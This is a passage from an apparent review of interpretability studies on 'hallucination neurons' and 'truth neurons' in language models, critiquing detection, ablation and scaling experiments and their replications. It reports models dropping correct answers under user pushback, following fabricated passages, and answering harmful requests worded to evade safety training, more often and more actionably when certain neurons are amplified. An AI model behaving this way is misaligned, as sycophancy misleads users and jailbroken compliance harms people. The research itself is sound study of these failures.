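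Detection carried over from trivia to biomedicine with a loss of about three to twelve points, but both datasets consist of short factual questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found much weaker transfer between more varied tasks, such as answering legal questions and detecting flaws in code.

### Amplifying and suppressing H-neurons

To test whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged and 3 triples their activations.

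Multiplying a neuron's activation multiplies its contribution score by almost the same factor, provided the neuron supplies only a small part of its layer's output. If the neuron's output vector is 1% as long as the layer's, tripling the activation raises the score from 1% to between 2.9% and 3.1%. The effect on the model's answers may still not be proportional, because later layers transform this layer's output.

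The researchers measured how often six models complied in four situations:

- **False premises.** The model receives a question that assumes something untrue, such as that cats have feathers. It complies if it answers without correcting the assumption.
- **Misleading context.** The model reads a passage with fabricated evidence for a wrong answer. It complies if it gives the passage's answer.
- **Pushback.** The model answers a question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It complies if it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
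- **Harmful requests.** The model receives one of 390 requests that it should refuse, worded to get around its safety training. It complies if its response is harmful.

Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four situations. The average increase was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and about 2.4 in the three larger ones. Going from full suppression to tripled activity therefore raised compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

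Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust to such changes, but the difference is small and based on three models of each size. The researchers also scaled different proportions of neurons in different models, which could explain some of the difference in slopes. H-neurons made up 0.035% of the total in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.001% in Mistral-Small.

Compliance did not always rise steadily as the factor increased. On false premises and harmful requests, some models' compliance fluctuated or temporarily fell at intermediate factors. Under pushback, Gemma-3-4B's compliance first rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that strong amplification may produce activations unlike any the model encountered in training. This is plausible, but it also applies to the increases, since unusual activations could make a model comply more for reasons unrelated to what the neurons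 normally do.

### The over-compliance hypothesis

The researchers conclude that H-neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so compromises truth, safety or integrity. On this account, a model invents an answer to a trivia question for much the same reason that it agrees with a mistaken user. This would link sycophancy and harmful compliance to the guessing that Kalai and colleagues attribute to training incentives.

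The main argument for the hypothesis is that scaling the neurons affected responses to false premises, insistent users and dangerous requests, even though the researchers selected the neurons using only trivia questions that involved none of these. If the neurons only tracked obscure subjects, there would be no obvious reason to expect this.

But the tests don't distinguish a stronger tendency to comply from a weaker ability to notice problems. A model that fails to register that cats have no feathers will answer a question about their feathers. A model that loses track of its reasons for an answer will give it up more easily, and one that misjudges a request will not refuse it. Testing the scaled models on tasks such as proofreading a list of facts, where they must spot errors but nobody asks them to accept any, could separate the two explanations.

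None of the four benchmarks measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions, which is the behaviour the neurons are named after. The causal evidence is therefore about compliance, and it applies to hallucination only if the two share a mechanism, which is what needed to be shown.

The earlier work on sycophancy gives some reason to doubt that a single mechanism explains all untruthful answers. Chen and colleagues found that a vague "Are you sure?" affects the model partly through different attention heads than a user's wrong answer does. H-neurons could still influence both, for example at a later stage that the two routes share, but Gao and colleagues did not trace the neurons' inputs or where their outputs go.

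### When following the context is correct

The test of misleading context raises a further problem, because users often want a model to follow the passage they supply. An employee who asks about the company's new holiday policy needs the answer in the attached document, even if most companies have a different policy.

The test that Gao and colleagues used is part of *FaithEval*, which Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) created to measure whether models stay faithful to the documents they receive. For this part, Ming and colleagues took about 1,000 school-level science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong answer to each, such as that wood is magnetic. In their standard prompt, they instruct the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context". A model that answers "magnetic" has followed this instruction, and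 FaithEval marks the answer as correct.

Gao and colleagues use FaithEval's accuracy score as their compliance rate, so a rise that FaithEval would count as an improvement counts as over-compliance in their study. They describe the task as answering questions based on the fabricated information, so a model that complies is doing what the prompt requests. An answer that accurately reports what a passage states is not clearly untruthful, unless the user wanted to know about the world.

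In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that making models more factual can make them less faithful to the context they are given. Suppressing H-neurons might therefore help a model resist false documents but also make it worse at using correct ones.

Another part of FaithEval would test the hypothesis more directly. It has about 2,400 questions whose passages lack the information needed for an answer, and the prompt tells the model to respond "unknown" in that case. Models often answer anyway, which satisfies the apparent demand for an answer but violates an explicit instruction. Phi-3-medium, a model with 14 billion weights, got 75.8% of the questions right with the original passages but only 7.4% after the researchers removed the evidence. If H-neurons produce over-compliance, amplifying them should make models abstain less on these questions.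 If they only make models rely more on the context, amplifying them might not have this effect, or might even make models abstain more.

### Comparing H-neurons with random neurons

Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but not for scaling, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in behaviour depends on which neurons they scaled. Tripling the activity of any few dozen neurons might disturb a model enough to make it miss false premises.

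A later independent rerun on Gemma-3-4B, published online as *Current results*, partly fills this gap. Scaling 38 H-neurons raised compliance with misleading context by 2.09 percentage points for each one-unit increase in the scaling factor, while scaling sets of 38 random neurons raised it by 0.02 points on average. In that model, at least, the effect on this test depends on which neurons are scaled.

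A stricter comparison would use neurons about as active as the H-neurons. The contribution score tends to select neurons with substantial output on answer tokens, while many randomly chosen neurons contribute almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that a layer's output comes mostly from a minority of its neurons. Tripling a contribution close to zero still leaves it close to zero, so a null result for random neurons is easy to obtain.

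### Evidence from base models

Gao and colleagues also asked whether H-neurons form in pretraining or post-training. They applied the classifiers trained on six assistant models, without retraining them, to the corresponding base models.

Base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers added "Answer:" to each question and kept only the first line of the response. They also switched from accuracy to AUROC because post-training changes the general level of activations. A threshold that suits the assistant may therefore be wrong for the base model, even if the neurons still rank false answers above true ones.

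The classifiers beat guessing for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and the two Mistral models scored above 0.86 on TriviaQA. The neurons that predict false answers in the assistant therefore already carried relevant information in the base model. However, the researchers compared these scores with guessing, which random neurons had also beaten in most of the earlier detection tests.

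A second analysis measured how much post-training had changed the neurons' weights. Each neuron has a row in W_up, which reads from the residual stream, and a column in W_down, which writes to the stream. For each of these two vectors, the researchers calculated the *cosine distance* between its versions before and after post-training. This distance is 0 if two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. They then standardised the two distances, averaged them and ranked all neurons from the most changed, at 0, to the least changed, at 1. A random set of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5.

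In Mistral-Small, the H-neurons had an average rank of about 0.97, so post-training changed them less than nearly all other neurons. The Gemma and Llama models showed a much weaker tendency, with averages above 0.58. The measure leaves out the neurons' rows in W_gate, which help determine when a neuron is active, so a neuron could rank as stable even if post-training had changed what activates it.

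The two analyses make it unlikely that post-training creates H-neurons from scratch. They don't show that over-compliance dates from pretraining, because the researchers tested whether the neurons predict errors in base models but did not scale their activations there. Post-training could also leave a neuron almost unchanged while altering the later layers that use its output. Ferrando and colleagues inferred that a signal for unfamiliar names already existed in the base model and acquired a new role in refusals. Similarly, a signal of uncertainty or obscurity from pretraining might become connected to compliant behaviour only when a developer trains the model to be helpful.

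### Neurons that support true answers

In *Truth Neurons*, seven months before the H-neuron paper, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons with the opposite role. Their method estimates how much each neuron changes the probability of a true or false answer, whereas the H-neuron method starts from how much a neuron contributes, whatever the effect. They also searched attention components, so some of the units they call neurons are outside the feed-forward layers.

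The researchers used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit false answers from models, such as those about common misconceptions. Each question came with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order, and the model had to reply with a letter. They chose this newer format because a simple set of rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions.

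They estimated each neuron's effect using *integrated gradients*. A gradient measures how much an output changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. Measuring it only at the neuron's actual activation can be misleading. Suppose the probability of the true answer rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.9. If the actual activation is 2, the gradient there is zero, which would suggest the neuron has no effect.

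Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a baseline activation to the actual one:

attribution = (n − n₀) × average of ∂f/∂n between n₀ and n

Here n is the actual activation, n₀ is the baseline and f is the probability of an answer. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 0.4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 0.4, the amount the neuron raised the probability. Li and colleagues approximated the average with 20 steps.

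For each neuron and question, they calculated this attribution for the letter of the true answer and subtracted the attribution for the letter of the false one. A neuron that raises the probability of the true answer by 0.4 and lowers that of the false one by 0.3 gets a difference of 0.7, while one that raises both by 0.4 gets 0. The subtraction removes neurons that only make the model more likely to reply with a letter.

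The researchers narrowed the candidates in three further steps. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, since the others might reflect missing knowledge. They then kept only neurons whose value exceeded a certain share of the strongest neuron's value on at least 40% of the questions. Finally, they tested whether each neuron's average difference was greater than zero, correcting for the large number of neurons tested.

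The researchers selected neurons using half of the questions and ran the statistical test on the other half. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some neurons will appear to predict true answers by chance, and testing them on the same questions would make those chance results look like evidence. On new questions, the apparent effect of such a neuron should usually shrink towards zero.

### Suppressing truth neurons

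Li and colleagues then set the selected neurons' activations to zero in six models and measured their accuracy on TruthfulQA. They repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Unchanged | Random neurons suppressed | Truth neurons suppressed | Number suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.67% | 65.91% | 58.59% | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.55% | 55.47% | 49.90% | 114 |
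| OLMo-2-7B | 50.76% | 51.42% | 49.38% | 655 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.15% | 62.10% | 43.31% | 37 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58.06% | 58.46% | 50.04% | 181 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 61.89% | 61.85% | 49.35% | 75 |

Suppressing the truth neurons lowered accuracy in every model, while suppressing random neurons changed almost nothing. The largest drop, almost 19 points, came from suppressing only 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing 655 neurons in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy by just over one point, but that model was already close to guessing.

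The researchers repeated each test ten times with the answers in different orders and found all six drops statistically significant. The drops are therefore larger than the variation caused by reordering the answers, but the repeats don't measure how much the drops would vary with different questions.

The choice of neurons also depended partly on the result. The researchers started with a threshold of 20% of the strongest neuron's value, then adjusted it for each model until suppression made a noticeable difference without destroying the model's ability to follow instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1% for Qwen to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. This tuning could have affected the size of the drop, even though splitting the questions in half keeps neurons selected by chance from skewing the statistical test.

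### Truth or multiple choice?

Four of the six models ended up within one point of 50%. A model would score about 50% if it could no longer recognise true answers, or if it still recognised them but could no longer match them to the right letter. The selection method can't separate these explanations, because a neuron that helps the model connect its preferred answer to "A" or "B" would also raise the probability of the correct letter. Llama-3.1-8B's 43.31% is harder to explain by guessing. The model may have come to favour the misconceptions, or it may sometimes have failed to produce a valid letter.

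The effects extended beyond TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA questions with one true and one false option, suppressing the same neurons lowered accuracy in all six models, by 0.6 to 11.3 points. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, suppression lowered accuracy in five models but raised it slightly in Qwen2.5-3B, from 62.10% to 62.70%. Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. However, both tests also required the model to choose a letter, and the researchers report no random-neuron comparison for either.

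Suppressing the 655 neurons identified in OLMo-2-7B lowered its TriviaQA accuracy by only 0.6 points, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 50.81% to 28.13%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A loss of truthfulness should have affected both tests, so the uneven drop looks more like damage to the model's handling of four-option questions. A test with free-form answers could help distinguish these explanations because it would remove the option letters.

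There is some evidence that the neurons do more than select letters. TruthfulQA questions all have the same format, yet suppressing the neurons had less effect on questions where the model might mix up two people than on those where it might mix up two places. Li and colleagues suggest that the questions about people depend on detailed facts about individuals, which the model stores separately from any general signal of truth. The neurons also clustered in the middle layers, with smaller concentrations in later ones, which matches where other researchers have found truth-related signals.

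### Why amplifying these neurons may not help

Evidence that suppressing a set of neurons makes a model less accurate doesn't support the claim that amplifying them would make it more accurate. Suppression results show what the neurons do on questions the model already gets right, but amplification would have to change its answers on questions it gets wrong.

Suppressing a truth neuron can create errors even when amplifying it corrects none. Suppose the true answer to one question wins by 1 point, and the neuron contributes 1.5 points in its favor. Without the neuron, the true answer would lose by 0.5. On a second question, the false answer leads by 2 points, and the neuron adds only 0.2 to the true one. Tripling the neuron's activation adds another 0.4, so the false answer still leads by 1.6. On a third question, the false answer leads by 1 point, and the neuron contributes 0.5 of that lead.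 Tripling its activation increases the lead to 2.

The selection method makes the second and third cases hard to rule out. Li and colleagues discarded every question that a model answered incorrectly, so their data contain no information about what the neurons do when the model errs. If the model errs because it lacks knowledge, there is also no true answer for a stronger truth signal to promote. The researchers did not test amplifying the neurons, and suggest only that future work could explore fine-tuning them.

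Suppressing H-neurons, which predict false answers, doesn't necessarily make a model give true ones. Cavus and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell slightly whether they suppressed its H-neurons or doubled their activation. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that simply turning the neurons up or down doesn't provide effective control, because an intervention has to reduce hallucinations without making the model less helpful.

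## Independent tests of the hallucination-neuron findings

In 2026, several researchers repeated parts of the H-neuron study. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict wrong answers to short factual questions, but found that many other neurons carry much the same information. Their results conflict on whether changing the selected neurons affects how often a model answers correctly.

### Predicting wrong answers again

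Cavus and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, one of the models in the original study, and MedGemma 4B, a version Google adapted for medicine. They largely followed Gao and colleagues' procedure, with ten attempts at each question, but trained a separate L1 classifier for each of three question sets. The table shows each classifier's AUROC on new questions from the same set, with the number of neurons it used in brackets.

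| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.811 (9) | 0.974 (8) | 0.628 (4) |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.735 (4) | 0.955 (7) | 0.612 (2) |

Cavus and colleagues replicated detection at roughly its original strength. With equal weight on true and false answers, their classifier trained on Gemma's trivia answers was right 71% of the time on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, compared with 77%, 71% and 71% for the same model in the original study. Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a blog post about another replication on Gemma 3 4B, reports 76.5% on TriviaQA. Accuracy is a fairer comparison than the gaps that Cavus and colleagues report, which are larger than the original ones for TriviaQA and BioASQ but measure the classifier's lead over guessing in AUROC, whereas the original gaps measure the H-neurons' lead over random neurons in accuracy.

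Cavus and colleagues count refusals as wrong answers when labeling examples, while Gao and colleagues left refusals out. The "hallucinated" examples in the Cavus study can therefore include questions that the model declined to answer all ten times, and its classifiers may partly be detecting whether the model answered or refused. That is probably easier than detecting whether an answer is true or false.

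### Why the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary

A classifier with an L1 penalty has no good way to choose between neurons that behave alike. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same contribution score x, and the classifier predicts best when their weights add up to 4. It could put all the weight on A, put it all on B, or give each a weight of 2. All three options give the same predictions, because 4x + 0x = 0x + 4x = 2x + 2x. They also have the same L1 penalty, because it adds up the sizes of the weights, which total 4 in each case.

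Real neurons are never exactly alike, so which one gets the weight can depend on the sample of questions. If B's scores separate right from wrong answers slightly better in one sample, B may get all the weight and A none, but the reverse may happen in another sample. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, leads the classifier to spread the weight over both neurons. For a total weight of 4, the penalty is 16 when one neuron has all of it and 8 when the two share it equally.

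Cavus and colleagues checked for this problem in three ways. They first looked for neurons outside the selected set whose scores correlated with those of a selected neuron. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of Gemma's 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set.

They then repeated the selection on five resampled versions of the training data and measured how much the resulting lists overlapped. The overlap between two lists is the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either, so two lists of ten that share six neurons would score 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open.

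Finally, they trained classifiers with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons. Only one of the ten TriviaQA neurons, two of the eight BioASQ neurons and none of the four NQ-Open neurons reappeared.

The correlations alone would be weak evidence. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron's score accounts for only about half the variation in the other's, so the two are not interchangeable. Cavus and colleagues also give no figure for randomly chosen neurons, which may have similarly correlated partners. But the unstable lists support the same conclusion, as does Nguyen's replication. Its top neuron, number 4288 in layer 20, had 1.65 times the weight of the runner-up. According to *Detection Is Not Enough*, Nguyen's project page, that neuron failed all six independent checks of its importance. When Nguyen loosened the penalty, the neuron disappeared from the classifier, the signal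 spread over 219 neurons with positive weights, and accuracy rose to 80.5%.

The choice of neurons isn't completely arbitrary, though. Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, when two random lists of that size would almost never share even one. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared on both, and also on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it alone as a next step. Gemma's lists for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common, but the classifier trained on NQ-Open still reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so two entirely different sets of neurons can carry overlapping information about errors.

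### Do random neurons work as well?

If the information is this widespread, a large enough random sample of neurons should contain it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical questions, using three medical models with about 7 billion weights each and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from four datasets, and the researchers labelled every answer as correct or hallucinated. They then trained linear probes on a single layer's activations around the point where the answer begins.

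The best probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the model. Probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer scored at most 0.007 lower. Choosing the most predictive neurons helped mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50, and the advantage disappeared by about 300. Probes trained with an L1 penalty still used 1,619 to 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer, although a stronger penalty would have kept fewer.

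These scores are hard to interpret because they pool the four datasets. Meditron-7B, one of the medical models, got 74% of the questions from US medical licensing exams wrong, but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A detector could therefore do well just by recognising which dataset a question came from. Given the sizes and error rates of the four datasets, such a detector would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron, where the best probe scored 0.80, and about 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA-7B, where the probe scored 0.77. On the licensing questions alone, probes for these two models scored below 0.6.

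Llama's results are more convincing. A probe that could only recognise which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.67, while the actual probe scored 0.86 on the pooled questions and nearly 0.8 within the licensing questions. But the comparison with random neurons used pooled questions for every model, so the 500 random neurons may partly indicate the type of question rather than whether the answer is correct.

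### Transfer to other kinds of task

Vaddi and Vaddi tested how far a detector's usefulness extends beyond the task it was trained for. They gave five models with 3 to 8 billion weights 1,000 questions from each of six domains:

- general trivia, from TriviaQA
- law, where the model picks the correct summary of a court's ruling
- finance, where it classifies the sentiment of a sentence from the news
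- school science
- moral judgement
- computer code, where it decides whether a piece of code has a security flaw

For each model, they trained a classifier on each domain and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains matched and 0.563 when they didn't. The drop ranged from 0.16 to 0.29 across the five models. Classifiers trained on trivia scored between 0.51 on code and 0.63 on moral judgement. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in each direction.

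Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Their data don't establish this, because the domains differ in more than knowledge. Only the trivia questions require a free-form answer. The other five tasks have fixed options, and any wrong choice counts as a hallucination. A model that misjudges the tone of a sentence about a company's profits hasn't invented a fact, and it may have had no option to abstain.

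Fixed options could also explain the study's strangest result, that some classifiers did much worse than guessing. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that neurons can predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But the score could also be this low if the model's mistakes are mostly "yes" answers about code and mostly "no" answers about morality. A classifier that had only learned to detect "yes" would then tend to rate correct moral answers as more likely to be mistakes than incorrect ones.

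Some test sets were also very small. Llama-3.1-8B had only 26 test examples for moral judgement, on which the trivia classifier scored 0.876, higher than the classifier trained on moral judgement, which scored 0.805.

Vaddi and Vaddi also don't divide the contribution score by the length of the layer's output, as the original method does. If a neuron adds a vector of length 2, its original score is 0.4 when the layer's output has length 5 and 0.2 when it has length 10. The simplified score is 2 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that dominates its layer from one that is active when the whole layer is. This omission probably doesn't explain the poor transfer, since Vankadaru and colleagues found that normalised scores and plain activations gave almost the same AUROC, though they compared them within one pool of medical questions, not across domains.

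Changing only the subject seems to lower scores less. Cavus and colleagues found that Gemma's trivia classifier scored 0.868 on BioASQ, which covers biomedicine but, like the trivia questions, asks for short free-form answers. In Vaddi and Vaddi's study, trivia classifiers averaged only 0.604 on school science, where the model picks one of four options. The studies also used different models and labelling rules, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the form of the task matters at least as much as its subject.

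Detectors don't always transfer between datasets on the same subject either. In the medical study, a Llama detector trained on entrance-exam questions scored 0.762 on the licensing questions but 0.630 on expert-labelled questions about research papers. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that probes can fail to transfer even between parts of a reference. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write references on computer science topics from memory and trained separate probes to detect errors in the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's identification number). Each probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the part it was trained on, but 0.46 to 0.59 on the other parts.

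### What changes when researchers switch the neurons off

Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing H-neurons unexpectedly made Gemma slightly less accurate. Gemma answered 49.6% of a sample of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 47.2% when its nine H-neurons were suppressed and 49.0% when their activations were doubled. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, one percentage point higher than suppressing the H-neurons. That difference is five questions in each sample of 500.

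The researchers describe the drop as statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their test compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one, so it doesn't show that H-neurons matter more than random ones. The MedGemma results give more reason for doubt. Suppressing the model's seven H-neurons lowered its accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a change twice as large.

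Suppressing H-neurons could reduce false answers without raising accuracy, because the model might become more cautious and decline more questions. Suppose it answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 wrongly. After suppression, it answers 48 correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines 12. It gives ten fewer false answers, but its accuracy drops by two points. Cavus and colleagues count refusals as errors, so their accuracy figures don't separate false answers from refusals.

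Cavus and colleagues' choice of neurons could also have affected their result. They kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, which can include neurons that predict correct answers, while Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights. Suppressing both kinds at once could lower accuracy, or the effects could cancel out.

### Why ablation can miss a cause

Other studies found no reliable effect. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the activations of hallucination neurons in three of their models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting the activations to zero raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, or about seven answers in 3,600 (p = 0.316). Tripling them changed the error rate by even less, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect.

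Vankadaru and colleagues steered individual neurons and two broader directions in each of their four models. Changing the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which is consistent with a small advantage for the selected neurons but not a large one. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Some combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers, and the researchers changed only one layer at a time.

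Redundancy is one possible explanation. Suppose "Pacific" leads "Indian" by 3 points, and neurons A and B each contribute 2 points to that lead. Ablating either neuron alone leaves "Pacific" ahead by 1 point, so the answer stays the same. The answer changes only when both are ablated, which puts "Pacific" 1 point behind. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. An L1 classifier makes this mistake more likely, because it may select A and leave out B.

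*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal version of this problem. In a tiny network, A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the network's output, so the standard ablation test can't show which one explains the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. If researchers instead force either A or B to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes, which shows that both are connected to it. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will separate the alternatives.

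A simpler explanation for a null result is that A may only be correlated with B and contribute nothing to the answer.

### A positive result for citations

To find neurons behind false citations, Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the correlation problem by using an *elastic net*, which combines the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty so that two similar neurons are more likely to be selected together. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that were selected more than 60% of the time and had positive weights. This left between 30 and 224 neurons for each field, out of about 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria.

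Suppressing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%. Suppressing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same approach barely changed DOI accuracy, slightly lowered year accuracy, and reduced the share of correct venues from 41.2% to 35.1%.

This is the most encouraging evidence that suppressing a few neurons can make a model more accurate, but the test was small. It covered about 100 references, so the improvement amounts to six or seven more correct titles. Across the five fields, the advantage over suppressing random neurons narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). That advantage is also exaggerated, because suppressing the random neurons reduced the share of correct titles to 59.9%. Such a drop is surprising, since these neurons made up a tiny fraction of the network and similar controls in other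 studies had almost no effect.

Amplification had a larger effect. Quadrupling the title neurons' activations reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but it also reduced correct author lists to zero. Without a test that amplifies random neurons by the same factor, general damage to the model's ability to write references remains a possible explanation.

### How scoring rules distorted the compliance results

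None of these accuracy tests directly contradicts Gao and colleagues, whose experiments measured compliance. Nguyen repeated some of those experiments and found that the effect was real but the scoring misrepresented it.

The earlier comparison of H-neurons with random neurons on misleading passages comes from this replication. Compliance rose by 6.3 percentage points between full suppression and tripled activity, and only about 14% of the questions ever changed outcome. *Progress — March 16–25*, one of Nguyen's weekly reports, lists eight sets of random neurons as controls.

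At high amplification, compliance at first seemed to fall on some questions. Gemma was still choosing the passage's answer, but it had begun to write out the option's text instead of its letter, and the scoring program counted these responses as non-compliant. When Nguyen matched the text to the options, compliance kept rising. *Current results* therefore describes the effect as a mixture of following the passage's content and drifting from the required format, not as a simple control for obedience.

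A second problem was that the measured effect on responses to harmful requests depended on the length limit. When Nguyen cut responses off after 256 tokens, the limit that Gao and colleagues also used, amplifying the neurons appeared to raise the share of harmful responses by 6.2 points. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the rise was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

The shorter limit hid harmful content that came late in a response. If a response opens with 300 tokens of warnings and then gives dangerous instructions, a judge given only the first 256 tokens will mark it as safe. If amplification shortens the warnings to 100 tokens, the instructions fall within the limit and the judge marks the response as harmful, so the count of harmful responses rises even though the model complied both times.

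Amplification did seem to make the harmful responses worse. The share graded highly actionable rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. These results come from one person's work on one small model, and the weekly report lists random-neuron controls only for misleading passages and false premises. The results are more a reason to recheck the original findings on harmful requests using longer responses than a finding about H-neurons in general.

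### False positives in networks that have learned nothing

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses because the researchers had tested a great many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

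Testing each of Gemma's 348,160 neurons at a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 17,000 by chance. The H-neuron studies avoid the simple version of this error by testing their classifiers on new questions.

A subtler version is harder to exclude. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Probes on every layer of the trained model were much more accurate than guessing, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random copies at any layer. The words of a review reveal a good deal about its sentiment, and some of that information survives in a random network. The probes' success was therefore not evidence that BERT had computed anything about sentiment.

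The same could be partly true of H-neurons. The classifier could be responding to rare names in the question rather than to how the model arrived at its answer. Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random neurons, but that doesn't rule this out, because both come from the same trained model. Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels, which rules out chance but not clues in the wording.

A better control would run the whole selection procedure on randomised copies of the model, using the same questions and answers. Twenty copies could be enough, because if the trained model outperforms all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. This control would test only whether the signal depends on what the model learned, not whether the selected neurons are the only ones that carry it or whether they cause errors.

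### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main interventions. Changes are in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Intervention | Outcome | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | From suppression to tripling | Compliance, average of four tests | About +7 to +9 | Not tested |
| Nguyen | From suppression to tripling | Compliance with misleading passages | +6.3 | About 0 |
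| Cavus and colleagues | Suppression, Gemma | Correct trivia answers | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Suppression | Wrong answers in six domains | +0.2 | About 0 |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Steering in one layer | Change in medical answers, on the study's own scale | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Chen and colleagues | Suppression of title neurons | Correct titles | +6.5 | −16.4 |

Independent tests in Gemma 3 4B support two of the original findings. A few neurons predict wrong answers to short factual questions, and scaling them changes how readily the model accepts statements in a prompt. Neither finding has been independently tested in the largest models that Gao and colleagues used. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claims that these are the particular neurons responsible for hallucination or that one set of them works across very different tasks.

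The findings probably conflict mostly because the studies measured different outcomes. A model can become less willing to accept a false passage without gaining any knowledge, so suppressing H-neurons could reduce compliance and leave accuracy unchanged. The false answers used to select H-neurons also came mostly from questions whose answers the model doesn't know. On such questions, suppression could at best make the model admit that it doesn't know, which wouldn't raise accuracy.

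Differences in the interventions may explain some of the remaining differences in results. Gao and colleagues scaled neurons with positive weights in every layer, while others included neurons with negative weights or changed only one layer. In tasks with fixed options, a small intervention also changes the model's answer only if it moves a different option into first place. A more informative experiment would scale the same neurons in the same model on free-form questions, use equally active random neurons as a control, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

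## Whether a single neuron can explain a false answer

The term "hallucination neuron" implies that a neuron has one function that a person can describe, and that this function explains the false answers the neuron's activity predicts. For years, most interpretability researchers doubted that single neurons had describable functions, but in 2026 several groups argued that most do. Even if they are right, a neuron with a clear function may explain little about why a particular answer is false.

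### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

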